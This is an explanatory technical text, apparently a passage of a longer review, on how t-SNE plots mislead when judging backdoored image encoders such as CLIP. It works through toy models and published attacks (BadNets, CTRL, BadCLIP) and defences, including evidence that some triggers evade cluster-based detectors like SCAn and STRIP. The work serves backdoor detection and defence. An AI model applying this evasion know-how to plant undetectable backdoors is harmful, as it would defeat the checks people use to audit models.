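$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i}=4\sum_j(p_{ij}-q_{ij})\,\frac{y_i-y_j}{1+\lVert y_i-y_j\rVert^2}$$

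Two points attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel if it is smaller. In the original experiments, the points started at random positions near the centre and moved for 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p_ij by 4, which makes clusters contract early and leaves empty space for them to move through. Gradient descent can get stuck in different local minima, so a different random start may give a different map.

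### Four images worked through

Take a photograph of a church and one of a dog, each with and without a trigger. Suppose the encoder behaves like the first toy encoder described earlier, which adds the same vector βt to every triggered image's content and rescales the result to length one. Let the two contents be at right angles and β² = 3. With a perplexity of 2, the numbers are:

| Pair | Squared distance | p_ij |
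|---|---|---|
| Triggered church and triggered dog | 0.5 | 0.179 |
| An image and its own triggered copy | 1 | 0.128 |
| Clean church and clean dog | 2 | 0.028 |
| A clean image and the other image's triggered copy | 2 | 0.018 |

For the triggered church, 72% of the probability goes to the triggered dog, 25% to its own clean copy and 3% to the clean dog. The last two rows have the same squared distance but different values of p_ij, because the triggered images have closer neighbours and t-SNE gives them a smaller width.

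If the four points lie on a line, one unit apart, in the order clean church, triggered church, triggered dog, clean dog, the KL divergence that t-SNE minimizes is about 0.08. With the clean images in the middle and the triggered ones at the ends, it is about 0.56. Starting from the first layout, gradient descent pulls the two triggered images closer together because their p (0.179) exceeds their q (0.125). The clean church and the triggered dog repel each other because their p (0.018) is below their q (0.05).

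### Neighbours survive, sizes and gaps do not

On 6,000 images of handwritten digits, t-SNE separated the ten digits almost perfectly without using the labels. Van der Maaten and Hinton also made a two-dimensional plot of digits with a variant of t-SNE for large datasets. Classifying each digit by its nearest neighbour worked at least as well in this plot as with the original 784 pixel values, with error rates of 5.13% and 5.75% respectively.

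In another example, closer to the case of a trigger, they plotted ten photographs each of 40 people, using pixel values. For some people, the photographs split into two clusters, usually because the person had turned their head, changed expression or put on glasses in some of them. A visible change was enough to divide pictures of one person, even without a backdoor or a trained encoder.

*How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, Distill, 2016) tests t-SNE on artificial data with known structure. When one cluster was ten times as spread out as another, t-SNE drew them about the same size. This happens because the widths σ_i adapt to local density, which expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones. A cluster of triggered images that looks as spread out as the clean images may therefore be far tighter in the original space.

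They also plotted three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the difference reasonably well, but at lower values all three clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed the distances well. The gap between clean and triggered images in a t-SNE plot is therefore not a usable measure of a backdoor's strength.

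### The dispute over cell maps

Biologists use such plots to display the activity of thousands of genes in thousands of cells, and have argued about them for years. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after the reduction to two dimensions. On average, fewer than about half of the neighbours were the same. They also built a method that forces the data into the shape of an elephant, and found that it preserved distances between and within cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP, a related method that tends to draw more compact clusters. They concluded that two-dimensional plots are counterproductive even for exploring data.

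Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the elephant result but disagreed about what it meant, because t-SNE isn't designed to preserve distances. Of each cell's ten nearest neighbours in the t-SNE plot, fewer than 40% were also among its ten nearest in the original data, but more than 90% were of the same cell type. In the elephant plot, under 62% were of the same type. So t-SNE often replaces a cell's close neighbours with other cells of the same type.

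This answers the elephant argument well, but Lause and colleagues deliberately did not address the rest of the earlier paper, and another of its results matters more for backdoors. Chari and Pachter examined cells from mouse embryos grown inside and outside the womb, after software had merged the two datasets. With one way of scaling the data, the two groups were well mixed in the original space but looked more separate on the plot. With another, many cells were completely unmixed in the original space but looked well mixed on the plot. These plots used UMAP, though a comparison of pancreas datasets showed similar distortions with t-SNE. A plot of clean and triggered images is also used to judge whether two groups mix, and it could exaggerate their separation or hide it.

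The projection method alone can affect how much groups of points appear to overlap in a plot. *scArchon*, a benchmark of models that predict how cells respond to a treatment, therefore shows its results with t-SNE, UMAP and a linear projection side by side.

The two sides agree that two-dimensional plots distort distances, and Lause and colleagues want any finding from a plot checked in the original data. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a 2025 review by 21 researchers including de Bodt and Diaz-Papkovich, likewise recommends using the plots to generate hypotheses, which then need separate tests. But *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers often use such plots to confirm claims as well as to explore. Papers on backdoors also use them for confirmation when they offer a plot as proof that an encoder has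 latched onto a trigger.

### Exaggerated and invented clusters

Theorists had already shown that sufficiently well-separated clusters stay separate in a t-SNE plot. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, asked whether a well-separated plot implies well-separated data. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which for image i is

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

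Here a_i is the average distance from image i to the other images in its own group, and b_i is the average distance from image i to the images in the nearest other group. The score is near 1 when groups are tight and far apart, near 0 when they are barely separated, and negative when the image is closer to another group than to its own.

Any dataset has a counterpart with the same t-SNE maps and a silhouette score as close to zero as one likes. This is because adding a constant K to every squared distance multiplies each exponential in the formula for p_{j|i} by the same factor, exp(−K/2σ_i²), which cancels. Suppose the squared distances are 0.5 within groups and 1.5 between them, which gives a silhouette score of 0.42. Adding 100 to all of them makes the distances 10.02 and 10.07 and lowers the score to 0.005, but the t-SNE plot would be identical.

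The clusters in the second plot exaggerate real differences in distance, because the order of the distances is the same in both datasets. A cluster of triggered images can therefore support the claim that these images are closer to one another than to clean images, but it can't show whether they are much closer.

t-SNE can also show clusters in data that have little or no cluster structure. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by at most 1%. Depending on the change, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots. Wattenberg and colleagues got dramatic clumps from random noise (500 points in 100 dimensions) at a perplexity of 2, though not at 30. t-SNE can also split data that vary continuously. According to *FUnc-SNE* (2025), it tends to do this where points are sparse, and changing the perplexity moves the splits.

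De Bodt and colleagues give an example with the genomes of 3,450 people, where t-SNE may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. An embedding that reflects a dog and the trigger equally could likewise land well inside the triggered cluster, and the plot wouldn't show that it still encodes the dog.

Recent theory doesn't discredit t-SNE altogether. *Modeling Heterogeneous Mediation Effects in Survival Analysis via an Interpretable M-Learner Framework* (2026) gives a new guarantee for a modified t-SNE when the data consist of a fixed number of clusters. But the guarantee assumes that the clusters exist, which is what a researcher inspecting an encoder is trying to find out. According to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026), it is still poorly understood whether new samples from the same source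 give similar plots.

### When triggered images change neighbours

The toy encoder makes it possible to calculate how strong a trigger must be before triggered images start to leave their clean copies. A triggered image has a cosine of 1/√(1+β²) with its own clean copy and, if the contents are unrelated, β²/(1+β²) with any other triggered image. The other triggered image is closer when

$$\beta^2>\sqrt{1+\beta^2}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \beta^2>\frac{1+\sqrt5}{2}\approx1.62$$

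At this point the cosine between an image and its triggered copy is 0.62, so the CleanCLIP distance d is about 0.76, less than half the poisoned encoder's 1.62. (The threshold for β² is also 1.62, by coincidence.) The trigger's contribution is only 1.27 times as long as the content's, compared with 5.2 times at d = 1.62. A separate cluster can therefore appear well before the trigger dominates the embedding.

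The calculation assumes that the contents of different images are at right angles. Real classes depart from this, because two photographs of churches have similar embeddings. If the most similar other photograph has a clean cosine of s with this one, its triggered copy becomes the nearest neighbour when

$$\sqrt{1+\beta^2}>\frac{1+\sqrt{5-4s}}{2}$$

so the change comes earlier:

| Clean cosine with the most similar photograph (s) | β² at the change | d at the change |
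|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

With s = 0.5, both repaired encoders in the CleanCLIP study would be past the change (d = 0.57 and 0.71), although the attack rarely worked on them any more. With s = 0.7, the encoder trained on clean data (d = 0.40) would be past it too. If these encoders resemble the toy, triggered images could be one another's nearest neighbours even without a working backdoor.

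They may not resemble it, however, because the toy also assumes that the trigger moves every image in exactly the same direction. A clean encoder might respond to noise on a church differently from noise on a dog. If the added vectors for two images with unrelated contents have a cosine of only 0.5, the change doesn't come until d = 1.17. The change comes at a smaller d when the contents are similar and at a larger d when the shifts are inconsistent, so the value for a real encoder has to be measured.

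A change of nearest neighbour also doesn't guarantee a visible gap, since the clean images still pull on their triggered copies. A clean church's nearest neighbour is its own triggered copy until the cosine between them falls below s, which happens at d = 1 when s = 0.5. Between d = 0.54 and d = 1, the triggered image is closest to another triggered image, but the clean image is still closest to its own triggered copy, so the plot may or may not show a gap. At d = 1.62, any clean photograph whose cosine with the clean church is above 0.19 is closer to it than its triggered copy is, so there is little attraction between the two groups.

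The same model shows what happens inside the triggered cluster. The squared distance between two triggered images is

$$\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert^2=\frac{2(1-s)}{1+\beta^2}$$

which is their clean squared distance divided by 1+β². At d = 1.62, two triggered images with unrelated contents have a squared distance of only 0.07, compared with 2 for the clean versions. But t-SNE ignores overall scale. If one plots the triggered images alone, this encoder gives the same picture as the clean images, with the same clusters of churches and dogs. The other toy encoder, which gives every triggered image the same embedding, leaves no classes to separate. In a joint plot coloured only by the presence of the trigger, both encoders show a triggered cluster. A second plot, with only the triggered images coloured by true class, can tell them apart.

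### Choices that change the picture

Researchers first choose which photographs to plot, and this choice affects how easily the triggered images separate from the clean ones. If the plot shows each photograph both with and without the trigger, the similarity between the two copies works against separation. This effect is absent if the clean and triggered images come from different photographs. In the toy model, a triggered church is then closer to another triggered church than to a clean one that is equally similar apart from the trigger, for any β above zero, so even a very weak trigger can separate the groups.

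The choice of classes also affects the plot. In a random sample of 500 photographs from 1,000 equally common classes, each photograph shares its class with only 0.5 others on average, so clean images have few close neighbours to compete with the trigger's effect. With ten classes of 50 photographs, each shares its class with 49 others, and the plot shows whether the trigger affects the grouping more than class does.

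When triggered images are a small share of the data, t-SNE may not show them as a cluster. With 10 triggered images among 500 clean ones and a perplexity of 30, each triggered image has only nine others like it, so clean images make up the rest of its neighbours. Bergam and colleagues found a similar effect with 50 fraudulent users among 5,050. The fraudulent users were clear outliers in the original data, but t-SNE mixed them with the other users. A linear projection kept most of them separate.

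Adding points can also distort a plot. In another of their experiments, 400 points in 2,000 dimensions formed two clear clusters until the researchers added one point at the average of all the data. That point was the nearest neighbour of most other points, and the clusters disappeared. A researcher who wants to mark the average embedding on a plot should add it after running t-SNE.

Perplexity affects how strongly an image is tied to its own copy. Consider an example with 500 unrelated photographs, each with and without the trigger, and β = 1, which is below the point where the nearest neighbours change. The clean copy gets about 82% of the triggered image's probability at a perplexity of 5, 56% at 30 and 36% at 100. The embeddings are identical in all three cases, but other triggered images have more influence on the plot at higher perplexities.

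t-SNE normally uses Euclidean distance, which depends on the length of the embeddings, whereas cosine similarity ignores length. If the embeddings aren't first normalised to length one, the toy encoder's neighbours change at β² = 2 instead of 1.62. In a real encoder, a trigger that mainly made embeddings longer could create a cluster in the plot without affecting zero-shot classification.

Many researchers also reduce the number of dimensions in the embeddings before running t-SNE, which speeds up the computation and removes some noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton reduced theirs to 30 with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. In a mixture of clean and triggered images, the trigger may well cause the greatest variation. With 500 unrelated contents in the toy model, reducing to 30 dimensions keeps the trigger's direction but only about 6%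 of the variation in content, and the average distances cross at a d of about 0.11 instead of 0.76. The effect should be smaller for real images, because their content is less evenly spread over the dimensions, but it still favours a triggered cluster.

The meaning of a t-SNE plot depends on which layer the vectors come from. For CLIP, the relevant vectors are the outputs of the final linear layer, because zero-shot classification uses them. Vectors from an earlier layer may cluster because the trigger is easy to distinguish at that layer, whether or not the difference reaches the output.

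The most familiar problem is that the plot can change with the random seed. Several runs will show whether a cluster depends on the starting positions, but a cluster that appears in every run may still come from noise in the sample. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP 1,000 times on a featureless three-dimensional cloud of points. The plots were almost identical, and all showed dense and sparse areas caused by sampling noise. They suggest adding a little noise to the data, or leaving out some of the points, before each run. Adding 1% to 5% noise reduced these false patterns without much loss of quality on average.

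### Controls for a plot of triggered images

The most important control is a t-SNE plot of the same clean and triggered images, embedded by a reference encoder and plotted with the same settings. The two encoders need separate t-SNE runs because their embeddings occupy different spaces. If the triggered images form a cluster in both plots, the cluster alone is not evidence of a backdoor. The comparison works best when the encoders' training differs only in the poisoned data.

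A harmless pattern can test whether the backdoored encoder responds to the trigger in particular. For a patch trigger, the researcher can paste a different square of noise of the same size in the same place. For a blended trigger, they can mix in a different noise pattern at the same strength. They can then plot the clean, triggered and harmless versions of each photograph together. If the harmless versions cluster too, the encoder may be sensitive to added patterns in general. If the harmless versions stay among the clean images and only the triggered ones separate, the encoder responds to this trigger in particular. Comparison with a reference encoder can't show this, because poisoned training might have made the backdoored encoder more sensitive to all patches.

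Repeating both plots with several seeds, perplexities of perhaps 5, 30 and 100, and random halves of the photographs can also help show whether the triggered cluster results from the choice of settings. It probably doesn't if the cluster appears in nearly all of the backdoored encoder's plots and hardly any of the reference encoder's.

### Statistics in the original space

None of these checks measures how large the effect is. To measure that, researchers need statistics computed from the embeddings before they are reduced to two dimensions. Lause and colleagues found much higher silhouette scores in the two-dimensional plots than in the original data, so a score computed from the plot would overstate how well the clusters separate.

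Pairwise cosine similarity is the simplest measure. The averages introduced earlier cover pairs of triggered images, pairs of clean images, and each image paired with its triggered copy. Reporting the average between triggered images and the clean versions of other photographs is also useful, because it shows whether the trigger moves images away from clean images in general.

The silhouette score should treat clean and triggered images as the two groups and be reported separately for each. In the toy model with many unrelated contents, triggered images score 0.38 when the nearest neighbours change and 0.81 at d = 1.62. Clean images score about 0 in both cases, because they are as far from one another as from the triggered images. An overall average of 0.4 would hide that the triggered images form a tight cluster while the clean images don't form a cluster.

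Neighbour purity is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours that have the same label, averaged over all n images:

$$P_k=\frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\{j\in N_k(i):\ell_j=\ell_i\}\big|$$

where N_k(i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours and ℓ_i is the label. If the label is whether the image has the trigger, and the groups are equally large and fully mixed, purity is about 50%. The choice of k can matter a lot. In the toy model with unrelated contents, purity for triggered images at k = 1 jumps from 0 to 100% when d passes 0.76. At k = 10 it is already 90% for the weakest trigger, because only one of the ten neighbours can be the image's own clean copy. Several values of k, each with the figure for the reference encoder, give a fairer picture than one.

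Purity can also be computed on the triggered images alone, with the true class as the label. This tests whether triggered images of churches still have other churches as neighbours, which the usual plot does not settle. The first toy encoder would score the same as on clean images, and the second no better than chance. A high score in a real encoder shows that the embeddings still reflect the images' content. A low score is less conclusive. The trigger's effect may vary enough between images to scramble the neighbours, even if a linear probe trained on triggered images could still recover the class.

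## Clustering patterns found in backdoored encoders

In published t-SNE plots of backdoored encoders, the triggered images sometimes form their own cluster, sometimes lie near clean photographs of the target class, and sometimes stay near clean photographs of their true class. A separate cluster supports the claim that the trigger draws different images together. Only a plot that shows triggered images near clean photographs of the target class supports the claim that the trigger moves images towards that class. A position near the true class counts against both claims. Much of the variation comes from whether training linked the trigger to the target through labels, captions or images alone.

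### Triggered images near the target class

Saha and colleagues, who attacked encoders trained without labels or captions, published an early plot of this kind. They picked ten classes, including the target, and plotted all 500 clean validation images of those classes together with 50 triggered images chosen at random from the same classes. They used MoCo v2, a contrastive method that matches altered copies of an image, to train the encoder. The backdoored encoder placed the triggered images near the clean images of the target class, while an encoder trained on clean data scattered them across the plot.

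This design is better than most because the clean encoder shows that the patch alone does not draw the images together. The plot also contains a clean copy of every triggered image, so each triggered image could have stayed near its copy. A small weakness is that about five of the 50 triggered images should already show the target class, so they belong near it with or without the trigger.

The paper gives the target class in this plot as Rottweiler in the text but tabby cat in the caption. The discrepancy matters because the attack worked much better when the target was tabby cat. Saha and colleagues also plotted embeddings from two encoders trained with related methods, MSF and BYOL, and the triggered images again clustered close to the target. The table shows how a linear probe trained on 1% of the labelled images classified the embeddings from all these encoders. The attack success rates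 are the paper's counts divided by the 4,950 validation images from other classes.

| Encoder and target class | Attack success | Probe accuracy on triggered images | Probe accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2, Rottweiler | 9% | 35.1% | 49.9% |
| MoCo v2, tabby cat | 30% | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| MSF, laptop | 27% | 37.3% | 59.4% |
| BYOL, gas mask | 74% | 19.0% | 60.6% |

Saha and colleagues argue that triggered images are misclassified because they lie closer to the target class. That is plausible, but their plots look much the same whether the attack succeeds on about a quarter of images or three quarters. In three of the four rows, the probe classified triggered images as their true class more often than as the target class. For the Rottweiler encoder, it classified 35.1% of triggered images correctly, compared with 46.4% for an encoder with no backdoor given images with the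 same patch. The backdoor therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the encoder retained much of the images' content, even though a plot may show all the triggered images grouped with Rottweilers.

The trigger seems to move images into a region of dogs or cats rather than to one exact class, so an attack success rate that counts only the exact class understates its effect. When Saha and colleagues attacked an encoder trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, again with Rottweiler as the target, the five classes that gained the most triggered images were Doberman, Staffordshire bullterrier, schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler. In another experiment, they put the trigger on ten kinds of cat, and the classes that gained the most images were Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby cat (608) and tiger cat (561).

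### With labels and without them

In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained networks on the same poisoned images with and without labels. They used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and two attacks. In the BadNets attack, the attacker adds a trigger patch to images of various classes and changes their labels to the target class. In the label-consistent attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

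After ordinary training with labels, the images with the trigger formed a separate cluster under both attacks. After training with SimCLR, a contrastive method that does not use labels, these images lay close to clean images of their true class.

Suppose a BadNets attack has the target "truck", and the poisoned images include ships and frogs with a patch. A network trained with labels learns to classify them all as trucks, and the patch is the only thing they share. Without the labels, nothing links the patch to trucks. The patch is also of little help in SimCLR training, where the network learns to match two altered copies of one image and distinguish them from other images, because a patch that appears on many images does not help to tell them apart. Huang, Li and colleagues add that the random crops and colour changes used in this training damage the trigger.

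The missing labels can't fully explain the result for the label-consistent attack. That attack puts the trigger only on images of the target class, so the link between trigger and class is still present in the unlabelled images. Saha and colleagues' attack relies on the same link and works. Random cropping may explain the difference, because it often cuts off the corner of an image. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2022) repeated Saha and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. It succeeded on 33.2% of images when the patch was at a random position, but on only 10.5%, about chance level for ten classes, when the patch was always in the lower right corner.

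The label-consistent plot also needs care because every poisoned training image in this attack truly belongs to the target class. Finding such an image near its true class is therefore not evidence against a backdoor. Only triggered images from other classes can provide that evidence, by appearing near their own true classes.

Huang, Li and colleagues conclude that self-supervised training can prevent backdoors, and they built a defence on that idea. The defence trains the encoder without labels, adds a classifier, and then ignores the labels that fit worst while training the whole network further. This should work against attacks that depend on wrong labels, but Li, Pang and colleagues showed that self-supervised training does not prevent all backdoor attacks. Their attack, CTRL, adds a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole image and survives cropping. With 1% of the training images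 poisoned, CTRL reached an attack success rate of 85.3% on a SimCLR encoder, whose accuracy on clean images was 80.5%.

The CTRL paper has t-SNE plots for two backdoored models. In the plot for the SimCLR encoder, the triggered images and the clean images of the target class were thoroughly mixed. For the other plot, Li, Pang and colleagues put the trigger on 1% of the training images, taken from all classes, and trained a network with labels. This second attack succeeded on 100% of images, more than the attack on SimCLR, yet its triggered images and the target class formed two well-separated clusters.

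A network trained with labels needs only to assign both clusters to the same class. Its last layer scores a class by the inner product of the embedding with the class's weight vector, and two embeddings can each have a cosine of 0.7 with that vector while being almost at right angles to each other. The training loss therefore doesn't require triggered images to have embeddings close to those of truck images, as long as the network classifies them as trucks.

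When an encoder is trained without labels, someone else later adds a classifier and trains it on clean images. The attack therefore has to place triggered images near the target class, because the classifier will label one a truck only if its embedding falls in the region learned from clean trucks. CLIP poisoned through captions is closer to the case with labels, because a triggered image only has to match the banana captions. This fits the CleanCLIP study, where the attack worked even though triggered images lay far from photographs of bananas.

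### How close triggered images come to the target

Li, Pang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the triggered images and the target class should merge. They assume that the encoder embeds a triggered image as a mixture, (1−α)f(x) + αf(r), where f(x) is the embedding of the clean image, f(r) is the embedding of the trigger, and α is the trigger's share. Training gives two altered copies of a poisoned image an inner product of at least 1−ε, where ε is small. Writing out that inner product, with x an image of the target class, gives

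$$(1-\alpha)^2+\alpha^2+2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,f(x)\cdot f(r)\;\ge\;1-\epsilon$$

and therefore

$$f(x)\cdot f(r)\;\ge\;1-\frac{\epsilon}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}$$

So the trigger's embedding has to point almost the same way as the target's. Now add the trigger to an image of another class whose content is at right angles to x. The inner product of its embedding with f(x) is then at least

$$\alpha-\frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

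With ε = 0.02, this lower limit is 0.48 at α = 0.5, rises to 0.80 at α = 0.9 and drops to −0.01 at α = 0.99. Li, Pang and colleagues infer that strengthening the trigger first moves the triggered images closer to the target and then away from it again.

The argument has two weaknesses. The lower limit on the similarity can fall without the similarity itself falling. The conclusion also depends mostly on the assumption about mixing. A mixture of two vectors at right angles is shorter than either of them, so two copies can reach an inner product near 1 only if the trigger and the target point the same way. But the toy encoder rescales its output, so it could satisfy the same training requirement with the trigger at right angles to all content. The requirement would then not move triggered images toward the target.

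Their measurements are more convincing. They took 800 clean images from each of the ten classes and made ten altered copies of each, which gives 80,000 embeddings. For each of 1,000 triggered images, they found the 100 nearest of these embeddings and counted how many belonged to the target class. The average share, which they call the entanglement ratio, is a form of neighbour purity:

$$\text{ER}=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big|\{j\in N_K(i):\text{class}(j)=\text{target}\}\big|,\qquad M=1000,\;K=100$$

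As the trigger grew stronger, the ratio rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. Attack success followed the same course with a delay, so over some range of trigger strengths the attack still worked on many images although their nearest clean neighbours mostly no longer belonged to the target class. In the network trained with labels, attack success rose to about 100% and stayed there.

These figures come from the full embedding space, so the distortions of t-SNE don't affect them. But because all 80,000 comparison images are clean, the ratio shows only which class is closest to the triggered images, not whether they mix with that class. If every triggered image sat in one tight clump just outside the target class, the ratio would still be 100%, because the nearest clean images would be those of the target. Checking for mixing requires the plot or a neighbour count that includes other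 triggered images.

### A cluster that a defence dispersed

Zhang and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings under BadCLIP, the attack with an optimised trigger, before and after applying their own defence. The triggered images clustered in the backdoored encoder and dispersed in the defended one.

The plot agrees with the encoder's output here, since the defence also brought zero-shot accuracy on triggered images back almost to a clean model's level. Most of these images had therefore moved to where they could be matched with the captions for their true classes, rather than dispersing at random. The defence only adds prompts, so the encoder's own weights could still carry a triggered image's content through to the embedding. The plot doesn't show whether any of that content reached the embedding before the defence was applied.

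The trigger itself may also cause part of the clustering seen before the defence. The attacker tunes the trigger on a clean CLIP model, so that model should also group images containing the trigger to some extent.

### Backdoors without a separate cluster

A backdoor can change an image's classification without moving its embedding far enough to form a new cluster. In the toy model, the church image has a similarity of 0.3 to the church caption and 0.1 to the banana caption. If the banana caption has a component of 0.45 along the trigger's direction and the church caption has none, a trigger of strength β = 0.5 adds 0.225 to the banana score, raising it to 0.325, above the church score. The distance d between the image and its triggered copy is only 0.21, about half the distance that the blended trigger caused in the clean encoder of the CleanCLIP study. Even if the most similar other photograph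 has a cosine of 0.7 with this one, the triggered image's nearest neighbour is still its own clean copy. A plot that included both copies would probably show no cluster of triggered images, although the backdoor would work on every image with a gap this small between the two caption scores.

The triggered images can also overlap with those of the target class, which makes them harder to detect with defences that expect two groups. Activation clustering looks for a class whose images split into two groups, using the silhouette score to judge the split. Li, Pang and colleagues tested it on their SimCLR encoder, giving it correct labels that a self-supervised encoder would not normally have. The target class scored lower than some normal classes, so the method did not single it out.

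SCAn, which fits a statistical model to clean embeddings and flags images that depart from it, was also tested on 5,000 triggered and 5,000 clean images. It was set to wrongly flag 0.5% of the clean ones.

| Attack | Triggered images detected |
|---|---|
| Trained with labels, patch trigger | 97.0% |
| Trained with labels, faint pattern over the whole image | 63.0% |
| Trained without labels (CTRL), faint pattern over the whole image | 28.0% |

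SCAn's score fell by 34 points when the trigger was changed but the labels were kept, and by another 35 when the labels were removed. Allowing more false alarms hardly helped, and at a 2% false alarm rate SCAn still found only 28.0% of the CTRL images. Much of its success against patch attacks therefore depended on the kind of trigger as well as the kind of training.

In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) studied encoders that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. One of their attacks follows BadEncoder and alters a released encoder so that it represents triggered images much like reference images of the target class. They tested the attack against STRIP, a defence that blends each input with other pictures and flags it if the prediction hardly varies. STRIP accepted 99.50% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images as clean,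 compared with 0.75% when the attacker had instead poisoned the labelled data used to train the classifier. Shen, He and colleagues suggest that the altered encoder represents triggered images so similarly to the reference images that STRIP treats them as ordinary members of the target class.

Attackers who know that defenders look for separation between triggered and clean images can try to avoid it. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues demonstrated attacks on image classifiers that make the two much harder to separate. The absence of a distinct cluster is therefore poor evidence that an encoder is safe.

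### Clusters without a backdoor

An encoder without a backdoor may group triggered images just because the trigger is conspicuous. The MoCo v2 encoder that Saha and colleagues trained on clean data did not do this, but the encoders in the study of masked image modelling behaved differently. Shen, He and colleagues trained masked autoencoders, a common type of masked image model, on 20 classes of ImageNet, with and without poisoned images. The trigger was a coloured square, placed either once at a random position or nine times across the image. They then trained a linear probe for each of two ten-class datasets and measured how often each probe assigned triggered images to the target class.

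| Trigger | Dataset | Encoder trained on clean data | Encoder trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | CIFAR-10 | 50.21% | 53.04% |
| Nine copies | CIFAR-10 | 57.04% | 98.89% |
| One copy | STL-10 | 15.10% | 28.88% |
| Nine copies | STL-10 | 17.51% | 97.74% |

With the clean encoder, the linear probe assigned half of the triggered CIFAR-10 images to a single class, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Because the probe is linear, the images' embeddings must have moved in a similar way, and a t-SNE plot could well show them together. With one copy of the trigger, the backdoored encoder's attack success rate was 53.04%. Without the clean encoder for comparison, that would look like a moderately strong backdoor, but poisoned training accounts for only 2.83 points of it.

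Shen, He and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 224, so a crisp coloured square probably stood out more on them than on the sharper STL-10 images. The grouping was also largely unrelated to the attack. Nine copies of another coloured square sent 57.61% of triggered CIFAR-10 images to the target class with the clean encoder and none with the poisoned one.

A trigger can also be easy to find in the embeddings of an encoder that has no backdoor. Shen, He and colleagues used an unmodified public encoder and poisoned only the labelled images used to train the classifier on top. The trigger was a white square of 5 by 5 pixels, or 0.05% of the image. With 50 poisoned images among 50,000, the attack succeeded on 89.37% of CIFAR-10 images. The clean encoder's embeddings must have represented the square in a form that a linear classifier could use.

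*SABRE-FL* (2025) is a defence for federated prompt learning, in which many participants jointly train a few vectors that stand in for the wording of the captions, while CLIP's own encoders stay fixed. Its plot of CLIP's image embeddings shows a clear divide between clean images and images with a trigger that the attacker has optimised. Because the image encoder is unchanged, the backdoor is in the learned vectors. A defender can train a detector on the divide, but it is not evidence of a poisoned encoder.

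### Looking for outliers in the full space

A defender who has the training data can search the embeddings directly instead of plotting them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that CLIP's embeddings of poisoned images lie in unusually sparse regions. This seems to contradict the plots, in which triggered images form dense clusters.

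Whether triggered images form a visible cluster depends on how many are plotted. A researcher drawing a t-SNE plot may add the trigger to half of the images, so each triggered image has hundreds of others to cluster with. Triggered images are much rarer in the training data. The CleanCLIP experiments poisoned 1,500 of 3 million images, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain one on average. That image would appear as an isolated point away from its own class.

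Local outlier detectors measure this. A simple one compares the distance d_k(x) from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour with the same distance for each of those neighbours:

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(x)}\frac{d_k(x)}{d_k(o)}$$

An image whose surroundings are as dense as those of its neighbours scores about 1. Suppose each clean image has k other photographs at a cosine of 0.5, or a distance of 1. In the toy encoder with β = 5.2, the trigger lowers those cosines to 0.09 and raises the distance to 1.35, so a lone triggered image scores about 1.35. If the sample contains more than k triggered images, they are one another's nearest neighbours, at distances of about 0.27 or less. Their scores then drop back to about 1, and the detector would miss them even though such a dense cluster is striking in a plot. With k = 16 and a sample of 2,000, this happens at a poisoning rate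 of roughly 0.8%.

Methods that analyse the dataset as a whole can miss poisoned images when there are few of them. Shen, He and colleagues tested spectral signatures, which scores images by how far they stand out along the main directions of variation. When half of the labelled CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, the poisoned images had a higher average score than the clean ones (7.83 against 5.67). When 1% were poisoned, their average was lower (5.55 against 7.82), although the attack still succeeded on 94.67% of images. With so few poisoned images, the main directions of variation reflect ordinary differences between pictures.

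Poisoning rates in attacks on CLIP are usually far below 1%, which suits local detectors. Huang, Erfani and colleagues report that these detectors find the poisoned images easily, while existing methods for detecting backdoor samples fail. Results varied with the trigger and the encoder and were weaker for a ViT-B/16. They estimate that cleaning a dataset of 3 million images takes less than 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. Detection requires the training data but not knowledge of the trigger.

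*Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes BDetCLIP, a method that checks a single image at test time by comparing it with text instead of with its neighbours. A language model writes accurate descriptions of each class, along with random texts that don't fit it. Switching between the two changes a clean image's similarity to the text, so BDetCLIP flags images whose similarity hardly changes. Niu, He and colleagues report that it is more accurate and faster than earlier detectors.

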